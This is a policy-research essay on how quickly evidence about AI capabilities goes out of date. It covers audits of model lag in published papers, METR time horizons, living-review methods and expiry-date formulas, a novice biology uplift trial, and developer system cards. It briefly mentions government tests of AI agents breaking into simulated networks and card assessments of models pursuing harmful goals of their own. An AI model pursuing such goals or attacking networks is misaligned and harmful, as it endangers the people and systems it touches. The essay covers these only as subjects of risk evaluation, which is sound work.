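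A test that every new model passes can still be useful. Successful runs of the same attack cost a median of $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. A government also doesn't need to know a model's exact limits to see that companies should improve their security. The main drawback is that once scores reach 100%, they can't show how much better the next model is.

The institute plans to strengthen the network's internal barriers and to test models from two starting points, one inside the network and one outside. If the next version also takes months to build, its designers will have to guess how capable the models will be by the time it is ready.

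## How quickly does capability evidence go out of date?

Academic researchers have the same problem as AISI's test designers. Someone who tests a chatbot on medical questions may spend months analysing the answers, writing the paper and waiting for reviewers, while developers keep releasing new models. By the time a curator finds the paper, its results may describe a model that few people still use.

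Two audits from 2026 looked at how often this happens. The larger one, *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), searched OpenAlex, an open index of academic work, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 with keywords such as "large language model" or "ChatGPT". It found 112,303 candidates and kept the 18,574 that tested at least one named model on a task in a field such as medicine, law, coding or education and reported a numerical result.

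There were too many papers to read by hand, so the researchers used an AI model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to read every title and abstract, as well as the full text of the 4,766 papers they could get in usable form. They checked its work against 231 papers they had labelled themselves. When they disagreed on a label, they used a language model to settle it.

### How far behind the tested models are

Gringras and Salahshoor measured distance with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor subtracted the score of the most capable model tested from that of the best publicly available model at the time of the test. For example, if a team tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 142.0, when the best available model scored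 149.9, the same as Claude Opus 4.5, the gap would be 7.9 points.

The median gap in score between the models in papers and the best available model was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers where it could be calculated, and it was growing by 4.07 points a year. The best available score rose by about 12.5 points a year over the same period, so the median paper was about ten months of progress behind. The models in papers improved about two-thirds as fast as the best ones.

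About 17% of the papers tested the best model of the day. In a quarter of them, the gap between the tested model and the best one was more than 16 points. The median gap was 3.09 points in scientific reasoning and 12.63 in education.

These figures depend heavily on assumed testing dates. Only 18.4% of the papers with full text report when testing took place. For nearly all the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that it took place 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that reported a date and tested models with an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or a little over three months of progress.

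One possible explanation is that researchers who record the date also take more care to use a recent model. Another is that the 180-day delay assumed for undated papers is too short. If a team ran its tests a year before publication, the best model then was weaker, and the true gap was smaller than the estimate. When Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a delay of 365 days instead, the median for undated papers fell to 3.83 points, close to the figure for dated ones. This makes the second explanation plausible, but the two groups also differ in other ways. For example, 28% of medical papers state a date, compared with only 5% of coding papers.

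Someone who reads a paper on the day it appears probably cares more about which models are available now than about which were available during the tests. The estimate that assumes no delay comes closest to measuring the gap for this reader, with a median of 14.84 points, or over a year of progress. Gringras and Salahshoor warn against using the difference between these estimates to calculate how much of the gap is due to peer review, because the estimates rest on different assumptions and partly different papers.

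### Old models, weaker models and missing settings

Gringras and Salahshoor distinguish three ways a published result can understate what AI can do. The first is temporal lag, where researchers tested a model that newer ones had already overtaken. The second is tier lag, where they tested a weaker member of a model family when a stronger one was available, such as GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o. The third is missing configuration, where they did not report how they set up the model, so readers can't tell how much of its ability the tests drew out.

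The estimate for tier lag is the least reliable. Gringras and Salahshoor looked at 4,014 papers for which a stronger sibling, released within 90 days of the tested model, was already available, and found a median gap of 12.63 points. Selecting only these papers guaranteed a positive gap. Almost two-thirds of them involve the same pair of models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose release dates in Epoch's data are exactly 90 days apart. If they had used OpenAI's release date for GPT-4, the pair would have fallen one day outside the limit, and the median would have been 8.54 points.

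The evidence that papers omit model settings is stronger. Among papers on models that can reason step by step before answering, only 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts state whether reasoning was on or off. Among papers on models that can use tools such as a web browser, 5.6% of full texts state whether the model had access to any. About 1% of the papers report every setting that applied.

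To illustrate how much these settings could matter, Gringras and Salahshoor start from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. They then apply nine downgrades, such as removing reasoning, tools and helpful software, and end at 9.9%. That final figure is calculated rather than measured. Six of the nine steps are estimates, the other three also involve a switch to an older model, and the calculation assumes that the steps don't affect one another. But the exercise shows how several modest handicaps could add up to a score that looks like a basic inability.

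Abstracts tend to obscure which model was tested and how it was set up. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that in 52.5% of abstracts the conclusion is about AI or language models in general rather than the model tested, and that the odds of this rose by about 23% a year. A curator who works from abstracts could record that "AI fails at clinical diagnosis" when the researchers had tested one small model with its reasoning turned off.

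### What the gap does not show

A study of an older model can still be accurate about that model, as Gringras and Salahshoor point out, and a newer model might fail in exactly the same way. They did not rerun any of the studies, so they don't know how many conclusions would change with a better model.

They also found no evidence that disappointing results come from researchers using worse models. Papers with negative conclusions were no further behind than papers with positive ones, to within about a point. If using an old model is a reason to dismiss a critical study, it is therefore equally a reason to dismiss an enthusiastic one.

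The exact size of the gap is also uncertain. Many authors write only "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor treat as GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they instead guessed the version from the date, the median fell to 9.01. Their search probably caught only about 60% of the relevant papers in the subjects where they checked. But the gap stayed positive and kept growing on two other scales of model capability and under every date assumption they tried.

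They also cite Bin Tareaf and colleagues (2026), who mapped 11,628 records on language models in medicine and found that the lag between a model's release and a study's publication was widening too.

### Model age in forty studies

In the smaller audit, *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) measured time instead of capability. For each of 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026, Iacono calculated the model age, which is the time between the release of the newest model tested and the study's appearance.

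| Type of publication | Number | Median model age |
|---|---|---|
| Journal articles | 25 | 395 days |
| Preprints | 14 | 56 days |
| Laboratory report | 1 | 49 days |
| All | 40 | 281 days |

In 35 of the 40 studies, researchers tested at least one model family that already had a public successor. Only three teams clearly updated their evidence by rerunning some or all of their tests on a newer model. A fourth added a late check on a newer model but didn't present it as an update. Seven teams gave a model identifier precise enough to show which version they had used.

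In one respect, model age understates how out of date the evidence is, because Iacono measured age from the newest model in each study, even when the researchers had mostly used older ones.

Preprints usually contain fresher evidence than journal articles, but even a new preprint can rely on old models. In three preprints that appeared on the same day in July 2026, the newest models were between 455 and 722 days old. Journal delays don't always explain why an article's evidence is old. One article came out three days after the journal accepted it, and its newest model was already about 287 days old.

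None of this gives a rate for the whole field, because Iacono chose the studies to cover a wide range of subjects, tasks and publication types. Such a sample is good for finding out what can happen, but its averages depend on which studies are in it. For example, the overall median of 281 days lies between the figures for journals and preprints. If Iacono had picked 25 preprints and 14 journal articles, the median would almost certainly have been much lower.

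Iacono also used no fixed search terms, kept no complete record of rejected studies, had no second person check the selection, and used a chatbot to help find candidates. Every study in the sample included an OpenAI model, which may be due as much to how Iacono searched as to which models researchers study. Iacono acknowledges these limits and publishes the coding for all 40 studies, so a reader can check each one. The systematic search by Gringras and Salahshoor is a better guide to rates, though its rates also apply only to the kinds of paper they could find.

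### The half-hour tasks

The International AI Safety Report can avoid some of these delays by using preprints and developers' own documents, but one of its main findings about capability still went out of date within months.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues claimed that AI agents could "reliably" complete some half-hour programming tasks. In later chapters of their report, "reliably" means 80% of the time, which they say is probably not good enough for unsupervised work in many professions. One chapter gives the length of these tasks as 25 minutes and another as 30. At a success rate of 50%, the length was just over two hours.

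Both chapters cite METR's 2025 research. The 25-minute and two-hour figures match METR's original estimates for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. If the figures came from those estimates, they described a model that was about six months old when the report appeared.

The Forecasting Research Institute reported in June that the best 80% time horizon had reached 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026. That is more than six times the half hour in the report, which had been out for only three months by that date.

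Some of the increase came from changes in measurement. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and recalculated the results for older models. GPT-5's 50% time horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. In March, METR corrected its estimates again, lowering those for recent models by up to 20%.

A fair comparison would use the same tasks for both dates. If GPT-5's 80% time horizon rose by the same proportion as its 50% horizon when METR changed the tasks, the 25 minutes would become about 39, and the growth between August and May would be slightly under fivefold instead of more than sevenfold. That is still a doubling about every four months, close to the 4.2 months that AISI estimated in May 2026 for METR's 80% time horizon. The adjustment is rough because the two horizons may not have risen by the same proportion.

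### How much can change before the next edition

A simple formula shows what this pace does to a published figure:

growth factor = 2^(t/T)

Here t is the time that has passed and T is the capability's doubling time, in the same units. The International AI Safety Report appeared about two months after its cut-off date. With a doubling time of four months, the growth factor is 2^(2/4), or about 1.4. The half-hour tasks would have become 42-minute tasks by publication, a difference unlikely to mislead readers.

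The wait for the next edition makes the figure much more outdated. If that edition comes out in February 2027, readers will have relied on the old figure until 14 months after the cut-off. The growth factor is then 2^(14/4), or about 11.3, so half an hour becomes more than five and a half hours. An official who reads the report in the month before it is replaced could be wrong by a factor of about eleven, even if they read it correctly.

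The answer depends heavily on the doubling time, and estimates differ. Bengio and colleagues use seven months, while METR estimated in January that the 50% time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

| Doubling time | Half-hour tasks after 2 months | Half-hour tasks after 14 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 37 minutes | 2 hours |
| 4 months | 42 minutes | 5 hours 39 minutes |
| 89 days | 48 minutes | almost 14 hours |

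By the same formula, with a doubling time of four months, the length of task that agents can complete would grow by a factor of about 1.4 in 56 days, the median model age of Iacono's preprints. It would grow more than ninefold in 395 days, the median for the journal articles. This suggests that a curator who accepts only journal articles will struggle to say anything current about a capability that improves this fast. Most of the journal articles Iacono examined were not about software tasks, so the ninefold growth doesn't measure how far off their findings were.

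The formula has limits. Capabilities jump when developers release models, so the smooth curve is only an average, and nobody knows how long the trend will last. The formula doesn't work for test scores that can't exceed 100%. It also applies to the length of well-defined software tasks, not to danger, so a model that can do tasks eleven times as long is not eleven times as likely to cause a disaster.

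### "Can" lasts longer than "cannot"

The half-hour claim is still true in one sense, because agents that can finish three-hour tasks can also finish many half-hour ones. A claim that AI can do something usually remains true as a minimum, but a claim that it cannot may become false with the next release, even if the original research contained no mistakes.

Bengio and colleagues make several statements of the second kind. They write that most experts agree AI cannot independently carry out projects lasting several days, and they write that reliable automation of long or complex tasks "remains infeasible". These judgements were reasonable on the evidence of 2025, and they may still be right about messy real projects, which METR's tasks don't closely resemble. But a reader should check these statements before any others in the report, and they are also the most likely to reassure a minister.

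Forecasts can go out of date just as fast. Bengio and colleagues report a study in which experts estimated a 50% chance that AI models would score 55% by 2027, and 75% by 2030, on undergraduate-level problems from the FrontierMath test. The United Nations panel's chart shows a best FrontierMath score of 88% by the spring of 2026. The two figures may not cover the same set of problems, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

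Old evidence can overstate the risks of AI as well as understate them. Developers fix weaknesses, so an old demonstration that people could easily bypass a model's safeguards may exaggerate the danger from its successor.

### The comparison with medicine

*How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?* (Shojania et al., 2007) searched for later evidence that would have justified updating 100 medical reviews published between 1995 and 2005. This included new trials that changed whether a result was statistically significant or changed the estimated size of an effect by at least half, as well as news of a serious harm or a better treatment.

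The median review lasted 5.5 years before showing a sign that it needed updating. 23% of the reviews showed one within two years, and 7% already did on the day they came out. Reviews about the heart and circulation went out of date sooner than the rest. Even in medicine, a single update schedule for every subject would update some reviews too late and others more often than necessary.

One of the same tests gives a very different answer for AI. With a doubling time of four months, the length of task that agents can complete grows by half in about ten weeks, so the half-hour figure would have needed updating at roughly the time the report was published. This shows that an update schedule borrowed from medicine would not work for capability claims. The comparison is harsh, since it sets one of the fastest-changing numbers in AI against whole medical reviews, and much of the International AI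 Safety Report will last far longer.

Medical and AI evidence also go out of date for different reasons. A new trial of an old drug measures the same effect as earlier trials, so reviewers can combine them to get a more precise estimate. A test of a new AI model measures something that did not exist before, so combining the results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 would give a precise average that describes neither model.

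### Findings that age slowly

Iacono argues that curators should judge the age of each claim rather than of the whole paper, and calls the extent to which a conclusion still holds after models, tools and their use have changed "claim currency". In Iacono's scheme, accuracy scores, rankings and statements about what AI can or cannot do are highly sensitive to new models. How a product behaves, such as which requests it refuses, can change whenever the company alters the product. Patterns of error vary in how long they last, because a model may keep making the same kind of mistake after its score improves. Findings about people and institutions, such as whether students trust a chatbot or how a hospital fits one into its routine, often last longest. The proposal is sensible, but nobody has yet tested it by following claims over time.

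Many studies contain some findings that go out of date quickly and others that last longer. Bengio and colleagues describe one in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down by 19% on complex tasks, although the programmers believed the tools were making them faster. The 19% figure applies to tools from early 2025, and better tools could easily reverse the slowdown. The finding that people judge poorly how much AI helps them could well hold even for tools that do speed them up, because it concerns people rather than the tools.

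The same is true of research on languages. In another study that Bengio and colleagues cite, AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. Both scores have probably risen since. But the models did worse on Ethiopia at least partly because they learn mostly from English and Western text, and the mix of text they learn from will change much more slowly than the scores.

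Some statements hardly go out of date, because they follow from how the technology works. For example, a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, however capable later models become. Similarly, a model's failure on a test will still not prove that it lacks the capability being tested.

Findings about physical obstacles fall somewhere in between. A new chatbot doesn't supply the equipment and materials for a biological weapon, but it might supply more of the practical skill. A trial of whether AI helps novices in a laboratory can therefore go out of date even if the laboratory stays the same.

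## Can dated claims and faster updating keep an evidence base current?

Medical reviewers have worked on a slower version of this problem for years. Elliott, Turner and colleagues (2014) reported in *Living Systematic Reviews* that more than a year commonly passed between a team's last search and the publication of its review. In research on brain and spinal injuries, the median wait before a systematic review included a new study ranged from 2.5 to 6.5 years. Elliott and colleagues proposed the living review, in which a team keeps searching and updates an online review as new studies appear.

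### Which topics suit a living review

Cochrane published five pilot living reviews in 2017 and 2018. In later guidance, Cochrane (2019) tells teams to search the main databases monthly and decide in advance when new evidence will lead to a new version. It reserves living reviews for questions that are a priority for decision-makers, that current evidence leaves uncertain, and whose answers new studies are likely to change.

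Some questions about frontier AI are clearly a priority, such as whether an AI agent can break into a company's network, but many are not. A curator therefore has to judge priority for each question rather than for AI as a whole.

Cochrane expects a conclusion rated as high certainty to survive new studies, so a team can eventually stop looking for them. But even an excellent test of one AI model leaves people uncertain about its successor, so there is almost always enough uncertainty about current capability to justify looking for new evidence.

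New evidence on software tasks arrives constantly, but uplift studies on biological weapons are rare and expensive. A monthly search for them would usually find nothing, even while the models improved. Searching more often can't fix this, because the evidence will stay out of date until somebody pays for a new study.

A curator of AI evidence also has to watch for new models, since papers about them appear months later. The frequency of searches can vary too. *Interventions for treatment of COVID-19* (2020) planned weekly searches, with monthly committee meetings to discuss whether weekly searches were still necessary. An AI team could search weekly after a major release and monthly otherwise.

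Cochrane advises teams to check that they have a project manager, a search specialist and at least two people to screen new records every month. A broad AI search by Gringras and Salahshoor found about 2,200 candidate papers a month, of which about 360 met their criteria. A small team could keep up only with a much narrower question.

Living reviews became popular before anyone had shown that they were worth the effort. Heron, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive*, counted 97 on covid-19 alone by November 2022. Yet according to Cochrane's guidance, no research had compared the resources they need with those needed for ordinary updates.

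### When to update and when to stop

Elliott and colleagues match the amount of checking to how much new evidence changes the results. If a search finds nothing, the team changes only the date of the last search. If new studies barely affect the results, an editor can check the update. If new studies change the conclusion, outside experts should review the update quickly but thoroughly. This would work well for AI, where a full expert review of every new benchmark score would waste time.

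Frequent updating can also produce false alarms. Elliott and colleagues warn that reviewers who naively repeat a statistical test whenever new data arrive will find more effects that aren't real. Suppose a team runs 12 independent tests in a year, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%. It would be lower in medicine, where each new analysis reuses most of the old data, but separate tests of new AI models are closer to this example. Specialists disagree about the remedy. Elliott and colleagues discuss methods that adjust for repeated testing, but Cumpston and Flemyng (2024) say in *Updating a review* that Cochrane discourages these methods for most updated reviews. A curator can at least ask for a second test before changing an important claim.

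The rules for stopping a living review transfer less well to frontier AI risks. Song, Lian and colleagues (2026) say in *The Phases of Living Evidence Synthesis Using AI AI* that they will consider ending their living review if the evidence becomes conclusive, the topic stops mattering to decisions, no eligible study appears for 12 months, or the money runs out.

A curator could safely stop updating a claim that AI can do something once several good tests have confirmed it. But 12 months without a new study may mean only that nobody has tested the newer models. The curator should then mark the claim as out of date, because leaving it unchanged would suggest the question is settled.

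### Refreshing claims instead of papers

Because claims in the same paper age at different rates, Iacono proposes updating them individually, with a minimum action for each type:

| Type of claim | Sensitivity to new models or products | Minimum action |
|---|---|---|
| Current capability or ranking | High | Date the claim, list newer models, and retest if the conclusion could change |
| Behaviour of a product, such as its refusals | High | Record the full setup and decide which product changes call for a review |
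| Patterns and causes of error | Varies | Retest typical failures and explain which patterns should persist |
| Effects on people and institutions | Often lower | Keep the model's details and consider whether the effect depends on its abilities |

Iacono then recommends six practices for researchers:

1. State whether the claim describes one moment, current capability, a product's behaviour, or a human effect that should last longer.
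2. Publish "Model Facts", which include the exact model, the dates of the tests, the settings and the tools.
3. When a journal accepts the paper, add a note about newer models and which conclusions they might affect.
4. For important claims that are likely to change, choose in advance a small set of cases to run on a successor.
5. Keep the original analysis and publish the update as a separate, dated version.
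6. Decide what will prompt the next update, and write "this model achieved this score on this date" instead of "AI achieves this score".

The note about newer models takes little work. Iacono added one ten days after closing the audit, listing two new Google models and explaining why neither affected the results. The small retest in the fourth practice takes more work, but much less than repeating a whole study. It should include borderline cases and serious failures, since a successor model that improves only on easy cases won't change the conclusion.

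Model Facts can be hard to supply. Iacono used GPT-5.6 Sol Pro through ChatGPT to help write the paper and could not see exactly which version had answered. Anthropic has also reported that requests to Claude Fable 5 that trigger its safeguards may go to Opus 4.8 instead. Someone testing Fable 5 on dangerous biology, where a mistake matters most, could therefore record Opus 4.8's answers as Fable 5's.

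### The VERSIO-AI checklist

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a more detailed reporting standard, VERSIO-AI. Their 13 items fall into four groups:

- Identification covers the exact model version, the provider and means of access, and the dates of the tests.
- Context covers why the researchers chose that member of the model family, whether they claim to describe the best models or only some, and what they compared the model with.
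- Configuration covers whether reasoning was on, how much reasoning the model could do, its tools, the software around it, and the prompts.
- Interpretation covers random settings and the number of runs, and whether the conclusion fits the evidence.

Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject papers without review if they fail any of three checks on the model version, the scope of the claim, and the reasoning setting. Most authors could satisfy all three in about two sentences. A paper that tested only GPT-5.4 mini would fail if its claims were about the best models, but could pass if they were about models in everyday use.

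The checklist's separate specification has a different rule, under which journals would reject papers that omit the model version or the test date. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they have not reconciled the two rules. For an evidence base, the date matters more than the reasoning setting. A curator who doesn't know when a test was run can't tell which newer models to look for, and most papers omit the date.

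Nobody has shown that either proposal improves decisions. Iacono has not tested whether two reviewers would put the same claim in the same category, or whether a small retest predicts the result of a full one. Gringras and Salahshoor do not estimate what their checklist would achieve. They plan to repeat their audit in 2028, but say that linking any improvement to the checklist would take a different kind of study. In the meantime, researchers could give one group of officials a dated claim and another the undated version, then ask both what they think current models can do.

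### One entry, before and after a new model

The entry below shows how a curator could combine these ideas. The models and results are invented.

| Field | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How many of 100 simulated network break-ins can an AI agent complete? | Same |
| Claim | Model A completed 31. | Model B completed 64. Model A completed 40 in a rerun. |
| Model and version | Model A, version of 10 February 2026 | Model B, version of 12 May 2026; Model A, same version as before |
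| Elicitation | High reasoning setting, command line, no internet, one attempt per task | Same, but with better agent software for both models |
| Test date | 2–6 March 2026 | 18–22 May 2026 |
| Source type | Government institute's web report | Same |
| Strength | Moderate: good records, but one team and one set of tasks | Same |
| Review date | 6 July 2026 | 22 September 2026 |
| Early review if | The developer releases a successor, or someone finds a fault in the tasks | Same |
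| Status | Replaced on 1 June 2026 as evidence of current capability | Current |

The release of Model B triggered a review almost two months early. The testers had improved their software since March, so they also reran Model A. Model B completed 64 of the 100 tasks, 24 more than Model A under the same conditions. Without the rerun, a reader would credit Model B with the whole rise from Model A's earlier score of 31. The other nine tasks may have come from the better software, though with only 100 tasks they could also be luck.

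Published comparisons often lack such a rerun. Iacono cites OpenAI's SWE-bench Verified scores of 33.2% for GPT-4o and 74.9% for GPT-5, but warns that the prompts, tools and test software also differed. The two scores alone don't show how much of the 41.7-point gap came from the model.

The curator keeps version 1 at its own address, with a link to version 2, because version 1 is still an accurate record of Model A. Elliott and colleagues recommend citing a living review by its version and the date the reader consulted it. Anyone who cited version 1 in April can then show what they relied on. The curator also needs a list of every summary that uses the entry, or "31 of 100" could remain in a summary that ministers read.

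A dated claim stays true, but a minister can't learn from it what AI can do today. If the institute had not tested Model B, the curator could have written only that Model A completed 31 tasks in March and that newer models would probably do better. The curator should label the second part as a judgement. Careful wording can prevent a false impression of current AI, but the institute would still have to test Model B to find out how it performs.

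### Calendar, trigger or expiry date

Cumpston and Flemyng report that even medical reviewers have no consensus on when to update their reviews. A curator of AI evidence can update at fixed intervals or in response to particular events, or give each claim a date after which readers should stop treating it as current.

| Method | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Regular staff time, whether or not anything has changed | Fast-changing claims go out of date between updates |
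| Trigger | Constant monitoring and sudden bursts of work | Curators miss an event, or respond to so many that they fall behind |
| Expiry date | Setting a date for each claim, then renewing those that matter | Sound claims expire, or outdated ones last too long |

Updating on a fixed schedule is easiest to budget for and suits claims about people and institutions. But planned updates can run late, as those of the MIT risk repository apparently have.

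Using specific events to trigger reviews lets curators focus on where something has changed. The Key Updates to the International AI Safety Report worked roughly this way when capabilities jumped in 2025. But it is hard to choose which events should trigger a review. If every model release does, curators will be reviewing claims all the time. Companies can also change a product without announcing it, in which case no review is triggered.

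Expiry dates are the least familiar of the three, and Iacono warns that the table of claim types is not a validated expiry schedule. For a capability that grows at a steady rate, though, a curator can rearrange the growth formula to find a reasonable date:

time until expiry = T × log₂(k)

T is again the doubling time, and k is the largest factor by which the curator will let a figure be off. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every four months, and the curator will accept a figure that is too low by up to a factor of two, the claim expires four months after the test.

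The period has to start at the test date, not at publication. The claim about half-hour programming tasks in the 2026 International AI Safety Report probably dates from August 2025. If so, it would have expired under the four-month rule in December, two months before the report came out.

For test scores and findings about people, curators would have to guess the expiry date, and they would sometimes guess badly. But expiry dates have the big advantage of still working after the staff have left, because a website can automatically show a warning on an abandoned entry. The other methods, a calendar and a list of triggers, need somebody to act on them.

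The best arrangement is probably to give every capability claim an expiry date, watch for events that should prompt an update to the few claims that affect major decisions, and review everything else once a year. The database would then contain many expired claims, which would look untidy but would show funders which tests to pay for next.

### What AI tools can take over

AI could reduce the work involved. Song and colleagues reviewed 24 studies that used or developed AI or semi-automated tools for living reviews. They classed 12 of the 34 tools as AI and 22 as semi-automated, meaning that a person checks or decides at important points. Eighteen tools helped with searching and choosing studies, 20 with extracting data or judging bias, and 10 with analysis; some did more than one of these jobs. Only one, RobotReviewer LIVE, helped to update the published review.

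The time savings can be large. One tool cut the time to screen each abstract by 45.9%, and another team estimated savings of 2 to 13.2 hours. But only three of the 24 studies reported any measure of efficiency.

Recall, the share of relevant items that a tool found, averaged 96.24% across the nine studies that reported it. This simple average combines quite different results, since eight of the studies were about choosing papers and one was about extracting data. When a study gave a range, Song and colleagues used its midpoint.

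Even a tool with 96.24% recall will miss seven or eight of 200 relevant studies, and one of those might be the only study to find a dangerous capability. A living review normally screens only new records each month, so a paper that the tool wrongly rejects in March will stay excluded unless someone rechecks the old records.

Recall also doesn't measure how well a tool leaves out irrelevant papers. A tool that selected every paper would have perfect recall and save no work. Precision, the share of selected papers that are relevant, ranged from 0.2% to 100%. At 0.2%, a reviewer would have to read about 500 papers for each relevant one. Neither measure covers evidence outside the search, such as a developer's web post that no database lists. A tool that finds the right paper may also copy the wrong number from it.

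Choosing papers is also easier than deciding what they mean. An AI tool could drop the word "planted" from a claim about software vulnerabilities, as the International AI Safety Report did in its summary, and then repeat the mistake in every entry that used the claim. It could also fill an empty "model version" field with a plausible guess, which would be worse than a blank because nobody would know to check it.

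Gringras and Salahshoor ran into a related problem when they used an AI model to read thousands of abstracts. In a trial, they ran the same prompt twice with the randomness settings at zero, and the model changed about one in nine of its labels for how broadly a paper framed its conclusion. They add that two AI models can agree because they share a weakness. Iacono warns that a wrong release date can pass from the search into the calculations and then into the text, and that criticism from an AI model is not independent validation.

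Curators can let AI tools search, sort papers and flag expired claims, as long as people regularly check a random sample of what the tools reject. FrontierLag, a free tool from Gringras and Salahshoor, already estimates how far the models in a paper were behind the best ones. A person should still read the original source before changing a claim's wording or strength, and should preferably not rely on a model from the company whose products the claim is about.

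## How much evidence should be required, and from which sources?

A government with a perfectly maintained evidence base would still have to decide how much evidence to wait for before acting. Bengio and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma in which a government that acts too early may lock in useless or harmful measures, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to dangers it could have reduced.

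The United Nations panel worries mainly about waiting for evidence. Its members write that by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late to make the decision, and they mention no comparable downside to acting early when they state the dilemma. Guterres went further when he launched their report, telling governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). He added that the cost of waiting was rising, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*.

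How much proof a government needs depends on what it wants to do with it. In the simplest model, a rule is worth adopting if

p × H > C

where p is the probability that the danger is real, H is the harm the rule would then prevent, and C is what the rule costs. Suppose a disaster would cost $50 billion. A ban that costs $5 billion and would certainly prevent the disaster is worth having if p is above 10%. A duty to report test results might cost $5 million and prevent only 1% of the damage, yet it pays for itself if p is above 1%. For the gravest risks nobody can supply trustworthy numbers, but the comparison shows why the same thin evidence could justify a cheap rule and not an expensive one. Waiting, meanwhile, makes sense only if better evidence is likely to arrive before the harm does and could change the decision.

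### A careful trial of old models

The best evidence on a risk is often about models that developers have since replaced. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners in a real biology laboratory. It appears to be the study, partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, whose results came too late for the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

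For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that stand in for steps in making a virus. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the people who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

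Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference is far from statistically significant, and it is nearly uninformative because almost everyone failed. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

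Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need over 600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it, according to a standard sample-size formula.

The team then pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the team monitored. These results suggest that AI gave a modest benefit, but the team chose the pooled analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned one. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, and the AI users' faith in AI fell over the eight weeks while the other group's rose.

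A government could cite the trial as evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists within two months. It could add, with less confidence, that an average improvement of more than about 2.6 times on tasks like these is unlikely. The trial does not show that AI gives novices no help. The UK AI Security Institute found much larger uplift, but this does not contradict the trial, because the Institute's novices only had to write instructions. The trial also provides little evidence about weapons, because Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and they warn against treating their results as a worst case.

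Participants in the trial had GPT-5 for only the final two weeks. The results came out on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session. That is quick for a trial of this size, but it was still too slow to test a model while it was the newest. A 600-person version would probably take longer.

### Company reports on new models

System cards, by contrast, are more current but less independent. Anthropic issued cards for at least three releases between 28 May and 1 September 2026. Each card covered a model that was new at the time, but Anthropic ran or commissioned the tests, chose what to publish and drew the conclusions.

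Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and the risk that the model pursues harmful goals of its own. Anthropic concludes that the model does not advance the capability frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model. Six days after publication, Anthropic corrected one description of a test from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" (tokens are the pieces of text a model processes). Anyone who had copied the original entry would have recorded the wrong elicitation conditions. Anthropic dated the correction and put it at the front of the card, which is good practice, but only Anthropic could have noticed this kind of mistake.

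In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic argues that the model poses low risk because it shows no new worrying alignment-related traits and is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. This is reasonable, but if Anthropic got Fable 5 wrong, it probably got Opus 5 wrong too, so a curator should not count the two assessments as independent.

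A curator also has to check which version of a model a claim describes. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. A test showing that Fable 5.1 refuses such tasks would reveal very little about what someone could do with Mythos 5.1.

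Anthropic also decides what counts as dangerous, because it sets its own capability thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objects to a change in the threshold for new biological and chemical threats. A model used to meet it by being able to significantly help attackers. Now the model must be able to do the work of scarce, world-leading specialists, which is harder to satisfy. Anthropic calls the change a revision in the policy but a clarification in the card, and thezvi thinks calling it a clarification hides a weakening. A reader who sees "not crossed" in two successive cards needs to know whether the threshold changed between them. The United Nations panel similarly complains that developers across the industry set their own thresholds and nobody outside verifies them.

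A system card can therefore support a claim that a model did something under stated conditions, or that the developer added a safeguard for a stated reason. It gives weaker support to a claim that the model is safe. An admission of danger usually deserves more trust than a reassurance because it can cost the company money, though the company may also want to show customers how powerful its model is.

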